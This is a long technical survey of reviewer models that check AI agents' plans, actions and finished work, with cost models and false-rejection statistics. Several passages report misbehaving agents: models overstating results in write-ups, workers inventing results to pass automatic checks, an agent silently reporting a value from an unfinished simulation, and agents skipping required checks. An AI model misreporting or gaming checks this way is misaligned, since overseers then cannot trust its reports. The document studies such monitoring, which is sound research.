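An overeager action goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by transferring data or making an irreversible change. In a prompt-injection attack, text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

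The approval rate comes from requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% could be false rejections or actions that the users should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues list careless approval as one reason for building the reviewer, so user approval is an imperfect standard. The safety figures measure recall on test cases, not precision in real use. OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

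### Reviewing finished work

An action reviewer can approve every step of a task that ends in failure, so completion review starts with whether the result runs. Reading alone is a poor way to find out. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs that simulate how strongly one molecule binds to another. When a model reviewed and rewrote the draft but nobody ran it, none of the five attempts worked for any of the three molecular systems. When the agent got a summary of each completed trial before starting the next, all five worked. The second agent could also learn from earlier attempts, so running the code doesn't explain the whole difference.

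For this reason, some systems give test results priority over the reviewer's judgment. In *ExecuGraph* (2026), a reviewer lists possible failures in a program, but the harness accepts or rejects the program based only on the results of executed tests. The developers made this change after a confident but mistaken reviewer had blocked correct code.

A program can run without doing what the task requires. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the separate reviewers that raised accuracy all checked finished work for this problem. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that builds software and runs analysis tools on it. When the agent claims to be done, a judge with a separate context checks the claim. The full system succeeded on 89% of 35 tasks and did worse without the judge, although each version ran only once. The requirements don't always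 cover the work's full purpose, so a reviewer may also have to check whether the work has drifted from the original intent.

If someone approved a plan, the reviewer should check that the worker carried out each step. This can require reading the trajectory, because the result can be the same even when a step was skipped. For example, if the customer's flights are all still to come, the airline agent will make the same correct cancellation whether or not it checked for used flights. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that could see the steps flagged all 25 runs in which an agent had skipped a required check without leaving a sign of it in its reply, even though the judge's instructions asked only about the outcome. This figure is the judge's recall, and it doesn't show how many of its flags were false alarms.

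The worker's report also needs checking. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that two models failed to match a recent training method and then overstated their results in their write-ups.

Anthropic has built a reviewer into Claude Science, its tool for researchers. The reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. It looks for mismatches, such as a result that Claude reports as computed when nothing ran, a number that differs from the one in its source file, or an approved step that Claude didn't complete. It also checks whether citations support the claims attached to them. Each finding shows the claim and the evidence, with a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude then either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply.

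The reviewer doesn't rerun analyses. If a bug in a script writes a wrong number to a file and Claude copies that number correctly, the claim matches the record and the reviewer finds no mismatch. The reviewer can flag a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method, but it doesn't judge whether the method suited the research question. Anthropic's documentation gives no figures for how many errors the reviewer finds or how often it is right.

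*FactReview* (2026) gives some idea of how much these omissions might matter. It describes a system that checks the claims in scientific papers, partly by running their code. On 28 papers with code, removing the code runs raised the rate of "false support", in which the system marks a claim as supported when it shouldn't, from 6.5% to 8.0%. The benefit of a successful rerun may be larger, because the 28 include papers whose code never ran properly. In a separate comparison, removing the check of experimental design raised false support more, from 6.8% to 12.7%. For published papers, at least, checking the design seems to matter more than rerunning the code.

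### A gate before the job and a review after it

*A Robust Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system that simulates the behaviour of atoms in materials and uses reviewers both before and after execution. A central agent divides a request into subtasks and gives each one to a worker that specialises in a particular program. The worker for LAMMPS, a widely used simulation program, needs approval from a "critic committee" before it submits a job to the computing cluster. The committee reviews the other workers when they try to finish a subtask.

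The committee consists of two copies of GPT-5, which read the worker's full trajectory and vote separately. "Concern" means a possible problem, such as reporting on an output file without first looking at it, and "Reject" means a definite error. "Malicious" means that the worker knows it has failed and is inventing results to get past automatic checks.

| Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one "Malicious" | Fail |
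| At least one "Reject", or "Concern" from more than half the critics | Revise |
| Anything else | Pass |

With two critics, one "Concern" is exactly half the votes, so the work passes unless both raise one. After a "Revise" verdict, another model summarises the objections for the worker. The committee gets at most two turns, and the subtask fails if the verdict is still "Revise" after the second. By default, Paimon then clears the worker's memory and tries the subtask once more.

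The committee's largest reported gain from checking scripts before submission came on a thermal conductivity task, where the share of correct scripts rose from 72% to 95%. The worker often left out an option that the heat calculation needed. The simulation would have run without an error message and produced believable but wrong numbers. The critics found the omission by comparing the script with the program's documentation, before the job used any computing time.

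On a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the share of correct scripts rose only from 19% to 34%. Park and colleagues counted scripts after the committee had approved them, so about two thirds of the approved scripts for this task were still wrong. When they used the stronger GPT-5.4 for every role, the share of correct scripts rose to 64%.

The committee's review at the end of subtasks was tested on the final stage of a longer job, in which a worker calculates how fast lithium ions move through a liquid. Adding the committee raised the pass rate at this stage by 15.6 percentage points. Among runs that reached it, the share with wrong answers within a factor of two of the right one, which a user could easily believe, fell from 18.8% to 7.6%.

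Park and colleagues then ran the complete job 30 times with the committee in place. Four runs still ended in errors that the user would have had no reason to suspect. In one, the central agent reported a value from a simulation that had not run long enough, without mentioning the problem. The committee reviews the workers' subtasks, so it doesn't check the central agent's final report.

### Choosing when to review

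No published experiment seems to have compared plan review alone, completion review alone and both on the same tasks. Paimon's two gains come from different workers and different tasks, so they can't show whether plan review or completion review works better. Google reports that its planning critic reduced failures by 9.5%, but there is no matching figure for its critic that reads finished code. Soteria separates plan checks from checks during execution, but it uses formal proof instead of a reviewer model.

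MDForge comes close to such a comparison. A panel of three specialist models reviews each simulation program before it runs and the results afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with only one review, but they used the later review to assess the earlier one. A specialist gains influence over later decisions if its opinion before the run agrees with the panel's opinion afterwards. The panel may be wrong both times, but it has seen the results by the second review.

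*Vestrum* (2026), a method for improving harnesses automatically, tested self-checks at several stages. An agent that checked itself before each edit did no better than the ordinary agent. When the agent instead checked its finished work against each requirement, it solved two more tasks but failed others it had solved before. Neither version used a separate reviewer, so the results provide little evidence about whether one would help more at either stage.

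Without a direct comparison, a team can still estimate whether plan review is worth its price. The answer depends on the quantities in this invented example. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are flawed, and running a flawed plan wastes the whole cost of the run. Review costs $2 per plan and catches 60% of the flawed plans. It also sends back 10% of the sound ones, which costs $20 each time.

| Per 100 plans | A run costs $400 | A run costs $5 |
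|---|---|---|
| 12 wasted runs avoided | +$4,800 | +$60 |
| 8 sound plans sent back | −$160 | −$160 |
| 100 reviews | −$200 | −$200 |
| Total | +$4,440 | −$300 |

Plan review therefore gains about $44 per plan when a run costs $400 and loses $3 when it costs $5. If *p* is the share of flawed plans, *r* the reviewer's recall, *f* its false rejection rate, *C* the cost of a run, *k* the cost of sending back a sound plan and *c* the cost of a review, then

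$$\text{gain per plan} = p\,r\,C - (1-p)\,f\,k - c$$

With the figures above, the review saves more than it costs once a run costs more than $30. If only 5% of plans are flawed, that threshold rises to $130. For expensive runs, recall matters more than false rejections. At $400 a run, reducing recall from 60% to 50% costs $8 per plan, while increasing false rejections from 10% to 20% costs $1.60.

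The formula leaves out the cost of repairing a flawed plan, because the worker would have to repair it after a failed run anyway. It also assumes that every repair succeeds. For an irreversible action, *C* has to include the damage as well as the cost of the run, so reviewing the plan can be worthwhile even when the run costs almost nothing.

A guide for users of Anthropic's coding agent, *Reviewing Claude Code's work*, gives a similar rule, based on experience. It recommends reviewing the plan when a rerun would be slow or expensive, as with training a model or processing a large dataset. When a rerun would be quick and inexpensive, as with a small website edit, it recommends letting the agent try and then reviewing the changes. If the task is unfamiliar or the possible damage is unclear, the guide recommends doing both, which it calls "always safe".

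In the example, adding a plan review by default loses at most $3.60 per plan, even if the run is free. That is a small loss to risk when the cost of a failed run is unknown. But that limit assumes that a false rejection wastes $20 and leaves the plan as good as it was. If the worker changes a sound plan to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, the review can cause a failure.

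## How does access to documented intent change a reviewer's judgement?

Suppose a company's dashboard lists the orders that still have to ship. The function behind the list requests them from a database and returns an empty list if the database doesn't answer within two seconds. This is deliberate, because under a design note for the project, the dashboard must stay up even when one of its data sources fails.

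A reviewer without the note sees a function that hides a failure and proposes raising an error instead. With that change, the next slow response would take down the whole dashboard, although raising an error would be good advice in many programs. A reviewer with the note can accept the empty list and check whether the function logs the timeout, so that staff can tell a database failure from a day without orders.

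Six months later, the warehouse starts using the same function to decide which parcels to pack. An empty list now means that nothing ships, but nobody has updated the note. A reviewer that defers to the note lets a serious fault through. A reviewer without it gives the same advice as before, but this time something does need to change. Documented intent can therefore prevent false rejections and cause false acceptances. The note is good evidence of what somebody once decided, but the reviewer still has to check whether the recorded reason applies to every current use of the function.

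### How often reviewers object to deliberate choices

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines CodeRabbit's comments on public software projects and reports a real case similar to the first half of this example. CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase."

The study covers 31,073 comments that developers had replied to by September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of them. GPT-5.1 sorted the rejections by reason and attributed 23.7% of them, or about 13% of all comments, to an intended design trade-off. In these cases, the developer knew the code wasn't ideal and had chosen it anyway. Another 43.3% of the rejected comments described problems that didn't exist.

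Over the two years, a larger share of rejections involved a trade-off and a smaller share involved invalid suggestions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tool improved technically but not in adapting to what developers intend. But rejections became rarer overall, so objections to deliberate choices may not have become more common. The study leaves out more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments on these projects because nobody replied to them.

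Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of unresolved AI review comments for *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. Intentional design decisions accounted for 112 of them and incorrect suggestions for 67. In 64 of the 112, the code depended on project constraints that the agent couldn't see. In another discussion, the developers had made the opposite choice from the dashboard team. The agent suggested handling a missing value, and a developer answered, "we'd like the runtime error instead". A reviewer can't settle such cases from general knowledge of good code, because whether a pattern is right depends on the project.

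Neither study shows how many of these objections a design note would have prevented. Some of the constraints may never have been written down.

### What a reviewer can compare the work with

A harness can give a reviewer the user's request, a specification, a reference answer that the worker never sees, or the worker's explanation of its choices. The table shows how each applies to the dashboard.

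| Source | What the reviewer can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Request: "Show open orders on the dashboard" | Whether the dashboard shows open orders | It doesn't mention timeouts, so the reviewer has to guess |
| Specification or design note: the dashboard must stay up | Whether the empty list is deliberate | It may be incomplete, wrong or out of date |
| Reference answer: a finished version that handles timeouts | Whether both versions give the same results | A different result may also be correct |
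| Worker's account: "Returned an empty list to keep the dashboard up" | Whether the code does what the worker claims | It can present a guess as a decision |

### The user's request

Even a short request can have two valid readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appears more than once. A reviewer that has only the request can't tell which one the user meant.

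Gaps in prompts cause many of the faults in generated code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A reader could recognise over 80% of the bugs from a plain-language description of what the program did. Of those recognisable bugs, 43.6% to 46.7%, depending on the model, came from prompts that left something out. In one case, a program silently returned a fallback value when the user expected an error.

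Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often programs pass their visible tests but break a requirement that the request didn't state. In *DevIntent*, they took 49 short programming problems, removed some requirements from each description and turned them into hidden tests. Two models received the shortened description and one visible test, and wrote five solutions to each problem.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
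|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the visible test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Of these, solutions that broke a hidden requirement (average over problems) | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems where either all or none of the passing solutions did so | 45 of 47 | 42 of 46 |

One task was to return the unique elements of a list, but its description left out the original requirement to sort them. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. Another task was to find the prime factors of a number, and its description left out the requirement to put them in ascending order. All the solutions passed, because the usual method produces the factors in that order anyway.

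The last row of the table matters most for reviewers. If a model's five attempts at a problem nearly always succeed or fail together, a reviewer that is a fresh copy of that model may well read the request the same way the worker did. Starting with a fresh context also doesn't give the reviewer any requirement that is missing from the request.

The violation rates depend heavily on which requirements the researchers removed. One problem asked for a function that swaps capital and small letters, with a hidden requirement to reverse any text without letters, so that "1234" becomes "4321". No worker or reviewer could have guessed that. A single person decided what the intent behind each problem was, and the experiment tested models that write code, not models that review it. The results are good evidence that a passing test reveals little about requirements it doesn't cover, but they are not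 an estimate of how often code in real projects violates its developers' intent.

### A specification

A specification can answer these questions if it is right. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check exposed the gap by testing whether the specification ruled out wrong outputs. Such a check cannot show that a specification matches what the user wants, and Lahiri argues that only the user can confirm this.

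One way to get that confirmation is to ask the user about examples. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user approve or reject those outputs. In a study of 15 developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method relies on differences between the candidates, so it may miss a requirement that all of them omit, as often happened in *DevIntent*.

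A model can also misjudge whether code follows a written decision. Many software teams keep architectural decision records, short documents that, like the dashboard's note, state a design choice and the reasons for it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had four small open models compare such records with the code of real projects. The models were right 83% to 91% of the time on the 305 decisions that people also checked.

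The models had most trouble when the code couldn't settle whether a decision had been followed, for example because it concerned a team procedure. Three of the four models recognised only 64% to 69% of these cases and gave a verdict on the rest without the evidence for one. The fourth recognised 92%, but it also said that the code couldn't settle many decisions when it could. Larger current models may do better, but they too would need information from outside the code to judge these cases.

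To exclude out-of-date decisions, Su and colleagues dropped records marked "superseded", "deprecated" or similar before the review began, which left 1,317 of 1,471. This filter works only if somebody updates a record's status. The dashboard's note would have passed it, because nobody had withdrawn the note when the warehouse began to use the function. A reviewer could still catch the problem by comparing the note's date with later changes and checking which programs now call the function.

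A reviewer that has the right requirement can still reach the wrong verdict. In Farrag's study, reviewers always had the written requirement, but they rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Reviewers sometimes add requirements of their own.

### A hidden reference answer

Researchers sometimes give a reviewer information that the worker doesn't have, including the correct answer. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested what this adds in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. Smaller models handled customers' requests for a simulated airline and shop. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each one it judged wrong. The researchers trained the smaller models on these reviews and tested them on 60 new tasks without a reviewer.

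The experiment varied two things: privileged information (the correct actions, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's full scenario) and detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake, such as skipping a check that the company's policy requires. The table shows the share of tasks that each smaller model completed after training.

| What the reviewer had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
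|---|---|---|---|
| No training on reviews | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Privileged information only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Both | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

In this experiment, knowing what the task required helped reviewers more than guidance on how to review. Removing the privileged information from a reviewer with detailed instructions lowered success by 7.5 percentage points on average, while removing the detailed instructions from a reviewer with privileged information lowered it by 2.7 points.

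Training the smaller models on the written critiques as well as the corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 points across eight combinations of model and task set. Gemma 4 31B improved even after training on reviews of its own work, where the reviewer had more information than the worker but was no more capable. Its score rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on the customer-service tasks and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop, a simulated online store.

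These figures measure the models that learned from the reviews, so they don't show how many of the critiques were right. The privileged information also included both the customer's scenario, which describes what the customer wants, and the list of correct actions for achieving it. Zeng and colleagues removed them together, so the loss of either could account for the drop. A reviewer in ordinary use may know what the customer wants but will almost never have the list of correct actions.

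A reference answer can also make a reviewer too strict. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to rewrite popular Python libraries from specifications, then ran tests that people had written separately. A file-locking module passed none of its 13 tests and a module for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36, although both met their specifications. The specifications left details such as parameter names open, but the tests required particular choices. A reviewer that used those tests as its reference would have rejected valid work.

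### The worker's own account

A pull request normally has a title and a description of the change. *LAURA* (2025), a method for generating review comments, includes both in the reviewer's prompt because they help explain why the code changed. An agent that makes a change often writes the description too.

A worker's explanation can anchor a reviewer, who then judges the code by how well it fits that explanation. Suppose the worker had no design note and wrote that it "returned an empty list to keep the dashboard up". The reviewer may confirm that the code does this and never check whether anybody wanted it. This mistake is more likely if the worker puts the same sentence in a code comment or a new design note, where it looks like documented intent. The reviewer can distinguish it from earlier documented intent by checking who wrote the sentence and whether it existed before the task began.

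Withholding the worker's account would prevent anchoring, but the reviewer would miss any real explanation it contains and couldn't check its claims. A harness can instead have the reviewer read the task and the code first, form its own view of what the change does, and only then read the account. Zhang and colleagues' task-first reviewers did slightly better than their claim-guided ones when both saw only the changes, which is consistent with anchoring. This isn't a direct test, because claim-guided reviewers try to disprove the worker's claims.

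### How Meta infers intent and measures drift

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that infers what the developer wanted, scores how far the agent's code drifted from it, and picks out the parts of the change that most need a person's attention.

They began by comparing what human and AI reviewers comment on. A language model sorted the comments into six themes.

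| Theme | Human reviews | All AI reviews | AI reviews that authors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Best-practice comments make up 30.8% of AI reviews and 7.2% of human ones. Design comments are also much more common in AI reviews. Maddila and colleagues suspect that many of these are wrong because commenting on design requires deep knowledge of the project.

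The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human column contains only comments that led to a code change, while the column for all AI reviews includes comments that authors ignored. If human reviewers also make many style comments that authors ignore, those comments are missing from the table. The AI reviews that authors acted on have nearly the same distribution as the human ones. The table is better evidence of which comments lead to changes than of how human and AI reviewers differ.

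The reasons for a code change are often spread over several documents. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) presents a tool that gathers them and reports tests of it on 63 changes to open-source projects. ARCTIC infers the intent of a change from the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title, summary and test plan, the agent's plan, and any linked tasks or requirements. It doesn't have access to the code at this stage, because it might then infer the intent from what the agent did.

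ARCTIC's statement of intent should explain why the developer wanted the change. For example, the intent behind "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call" is to keep the application from hanging when the outside service stops responding. On 121 AI-generated changes, ARCTIC's statements had an F1 score of 0.86 against those written by a member of the research team. Another model compared the two sets to identify matches. A simpler version with a single prompt and less than a sixth as many tokens scored 0.84.

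A separate agent then reads the code change and lists in plain language what the change does. Maddila and colleagues call this step backtranslation. The agent doesn't see the summary, the test plan or the trajectory. Another model compares the list with the inferred intent and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the code change leaves part of the intent unmet or includes risky changes that nobody requested. Harmless or useful additions don't raise the score.

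For the dashboard, the list would include "returns an empty list when the database times out". Whether this counted as drift would depend on whether ARCTIC had found the design note. If the note were out of date, the code would match it and the score would stay low.

The separation protects the description of the code from anchoring better than it protects the statement of intent. ARCTIC can infer the intent partly from a title and summary that the agent wrote. If the agent misunderstood the task and wrote that misunderstanding into them, the code and the inferred intent could agree and both be wrong. The developer's own messages, when there are any, may correct this.

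Backtranslation can introduce its own errors. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) reports a similar step, in which a model derived requirements from existing programs. Human reviewers found that seven of the 114 requirements the model listed as implemented had not been implemented.

To test the drift scores, people rated 118 changes, spread roughly evenly across five categories. ARCTIC's category matched theirs for only 64.4% of the changes, but its agreement with them, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.907 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kappa can be high despite many mismatches because it penalises errors by the square of their distance, so missing by four categories counts 16 times as much as missing by one.

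| Drift category | Score | Changes | Share that ARCTIC put in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | 24 | 83.3% |
| Minor | 11–25 | 18 | 77.8% |
| Moderate | 26–50 | 20 | 35.0% |
| Significant | 51–75 | 25 | 36.0% |
| Major | 76–100 | 31 | 83.9% |

ARCTIC is therefore good at recognising changes that fully meet the developer's intent or miss it completely, but it is much less exact about changes that partly meet it. The scores could help a team decide which changes to look at first, but a gate with its threshold in the middle of the scale would often misclassify changes.

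Spotlight, the third part of ARCTIC, proposes parts of a change that deserve scrutiny, then checks each proposal against the code, the intent and the project's rules. It ranks the proposals that pass by severity and shows the top few. Maddila and colleagues compared it with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 298 changes. Human reviewers had identified at least one problem in 208 of them.

| Measure | Existing reviewer | Spotlight |
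|---|---|---|
| Right about whether to comment, changes with problems | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Right about whether to comment, all changes | 45.4% | 59.4% |
| Precision, changes with problems | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Recall, changes with problems | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Tokens per review | 417,849 | 84,757 |

Spotlight did better on changes with problems and cost much less, but its precision there was 0.108, so about nine in ten of its findings matched nothing the human reviewers had reported. Some of those findings may be real faults that the reviewers missed.

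Part of Spotlight's advantage seems to come from commenting more often. If every change counts equally in these averages, Spotlight correctly made no comment on about 62% of the 90 clean changes, compared with about 95% for the existing reviewer. Across all 298 changes, the two reviewers had almost the same precision and recall.

Maddila and colleagues introduced ARCTIC at Meta in stages in spring 2026. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. To see whether the drift score affected developers, the researchers compared successive versions of 193 changes. Drift fell by 5.76 points more when developers saw the score than when they didn't.

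The authors who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The statistical evidence is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.026 on one test and 0.063 on another. ARCTIC itself measured the outcome, and nobody independently checked whether the revised code was closer to what the authors wanted.

In the last stage, if a change passed ARCTIC's checks, its author could confirm that it was correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague's review. Meta has attributed no defects to these changes, but developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version.

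The number of self-reviewed changes isn't reported, so the difference could be due to chance. Developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects. Even so, changes that had passed extra checks should, if anything, be reverted less often than average. A count of zero defects is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a defect is counted only if somebody traces a failure back to the change that caused it.

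### Reviews with and without a specification

No available comparison isolates how much documented intent reduces bad proposals, because each also changed something else. Ding and Stevens come closest. When rewriting the Python libraries, they first gave reviewers only the code changes. The reviewers suggested behaviour beyond the original purpose, and some of the resulting changes improved the project's own benchmarks but made the modules less compatible with the libraries they were meant to replace. Ding and Stevens then settled the specification in advance and had reviewers link their findings to it.

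| | Without a fixed specification | With a fixed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per module | 19–34 | 4–5 |
| Findings that blocked acceptance, per module | 7 | 0–1 |
| Change in compatibility after review | −5.5 points | 0 points |

The loss of compatibility is direct evidence that reviews without a specification led to bad changes. But under the new rules, reviewers also couldn't suggest changes in behaviour and had to refer any doubts about the specification to the developer. The ban would have reduced such suggestions even if reviewers hadn't read the specification. Ding and Stevens also don't report whether the shorter reviews missed real faults.

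Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) built *SGCR*, a reviewer that checks code against specifications written by people. Developers at HiThink Research, a company in China, adopted 42% of its suggestions, compared with 22% of an ordinary model's. *SGCR* also has a separate process for finding and verifying problems that the specifications don't cover, so the specifications may account for only part of the gain.

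More information doesn't always improve a review. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, and they did better with a short prompt built around the diff than with additional material about the surrounding code. That material described the code's structure but not the developers' reasons for it, so a design note might have a different effect. Still, if a harness gives the reviewer every document it can find, the reviewer may miss the one sentence that explains why the code was written that way.

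## How often do reviewers reject correct work?

Jin and Chen measured how often reviewers reject programs that meet their written requirements. They used 737 short tasks from three public benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP (basic Python exercises) and QuixBugs (standard algorithms with known bugs). Each task came with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged the programs without running any code.

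The models worked with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the middle one also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, which has 164 programs of each kind.

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
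|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.44% | 0.61% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.54% | 5.49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.71% | 4.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.10% |

With the longest prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer faulty ones. GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs and accepted four fewer faulty ones. Claude rejected 16 more and accepted three fewer. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A team may accept the extra false alarms if missing a fault would do serious harm, but may not if every rejection goes to a busy developer.

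All the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model that doesn't reason before answering therefore chose "yes" or "no" before writing any explanation, so the request alone must have shifted its verdict. Jin and Chen suspect that asking a model for faults and repairs biases it towards finding faults.

### The reasons behind wrong rejections

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the reviewer gave. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The table illustrates each with an invented objection to a function that correctly takes 10% off orders of $50 or more.

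| Reason | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim of a logic error | 48.2% | "The discount calculation is wrong" |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must also reject negative prices" |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "An order of exactly $50 gets no discount" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The discount should apply to each item, not to the order" |

Reviewers rarely complained about style or speed. In most rejections, they made a claim about the program's behavior that a test could check, but they often didn't give an input on which the program would fail.

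GPT-4o gave an explanation that contradicted its verdict in 61 answers, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that the explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted its verdict in 147 answers, but in 88% of these it accepted a program while describing a defect.

Mahmud found similar causes in reviews of hardware designs. Reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a result has, and invented requirements about timing or resets. They also rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog.

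### Newer models and a corrected answer key

Some of the 4,190 rejections were probably right, because some of the "correct" programs had bugs. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the benchmark's reference program returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. Rejecting this program is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

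Farrag found that the code for verifying the MBPP programs defined tests but never ran them, so all 533 reference programs passed, as did 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the reference programs failed. The 533 pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so one mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times.

The newest model in the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

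| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed programs also checked against requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models and different settings account for the drop between the first two rows. Better labels explain most of the remaining drop, even though the last two rows also include Java programs, which the reviewers rejected more often than average. In one round of checks on rejected programs, Farrag confirmed defects in 39 that had been counted as correct. A reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

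Asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the original experiment and by 1.37 with the newer models and the same scoring. But with the newer models it no longer prevented many false acceptances, which fell only from 1.0% to 0.8% under the final labels. The main benefit for a developer was a usable fix, since 93.1% of the fixes for faulty programs passed their tests.

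The rates vary widely between models. With the longest prompt and the labels in the third row, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

The share of correct work that reviewers reject also varies between kinds of work. On Mahmud's hardware designs, Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct ones, GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%, and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Together, the twelve models Mahmud tested rejected 325 correct designs and accepted 59 faulty ones.

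Letting a reviewer run code doesn't guarantee fewer false rejections. In an exploratory test, Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review the HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. The six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs.

Codex ran commands in 171 of its reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the original failed. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, instructed their reviewers to test the worker's program. Some of Codex's 26 rejections may have been right, because this comparison uses the labels from before the final check.

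Whole patches for real projects are harder to judge than short functions. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a structured summary of each patch, the requirements and the work that might be missing. Nobody had checked these summaries for accuracy. In a test of only 32 patches, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the faulty ones and 86% of the acceptable ones. When it saw only the patch, it rejected almost none of the acceptable ones but caught only 27% of the faulty ones.

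### Why rejections become less reliable as workers improve

Precision falls as faulty work becomes rarer. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of work and has Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict-only error rates from HumanEval, which are 26.2% false rejection and 2.44% false acceptance.

| Faulty pieces | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
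| 500 | 488 | 131 | 79% |
| 100 | 98 | 236 | 29% |
| 10 | 10 | 259 | 4% |

The reviewer is the same in every row, and only the workers improve. A team that trusted its rejections when half of the agents' work was faulty should trust them much less when only a tenth is, because a fixer that acts on every rejection would then mostly be changing correct work.

The calculation is simpler with odds. If *r* is the recall and *f* the false rejection rate, then

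$$\text{odds of a fault after a rejection} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

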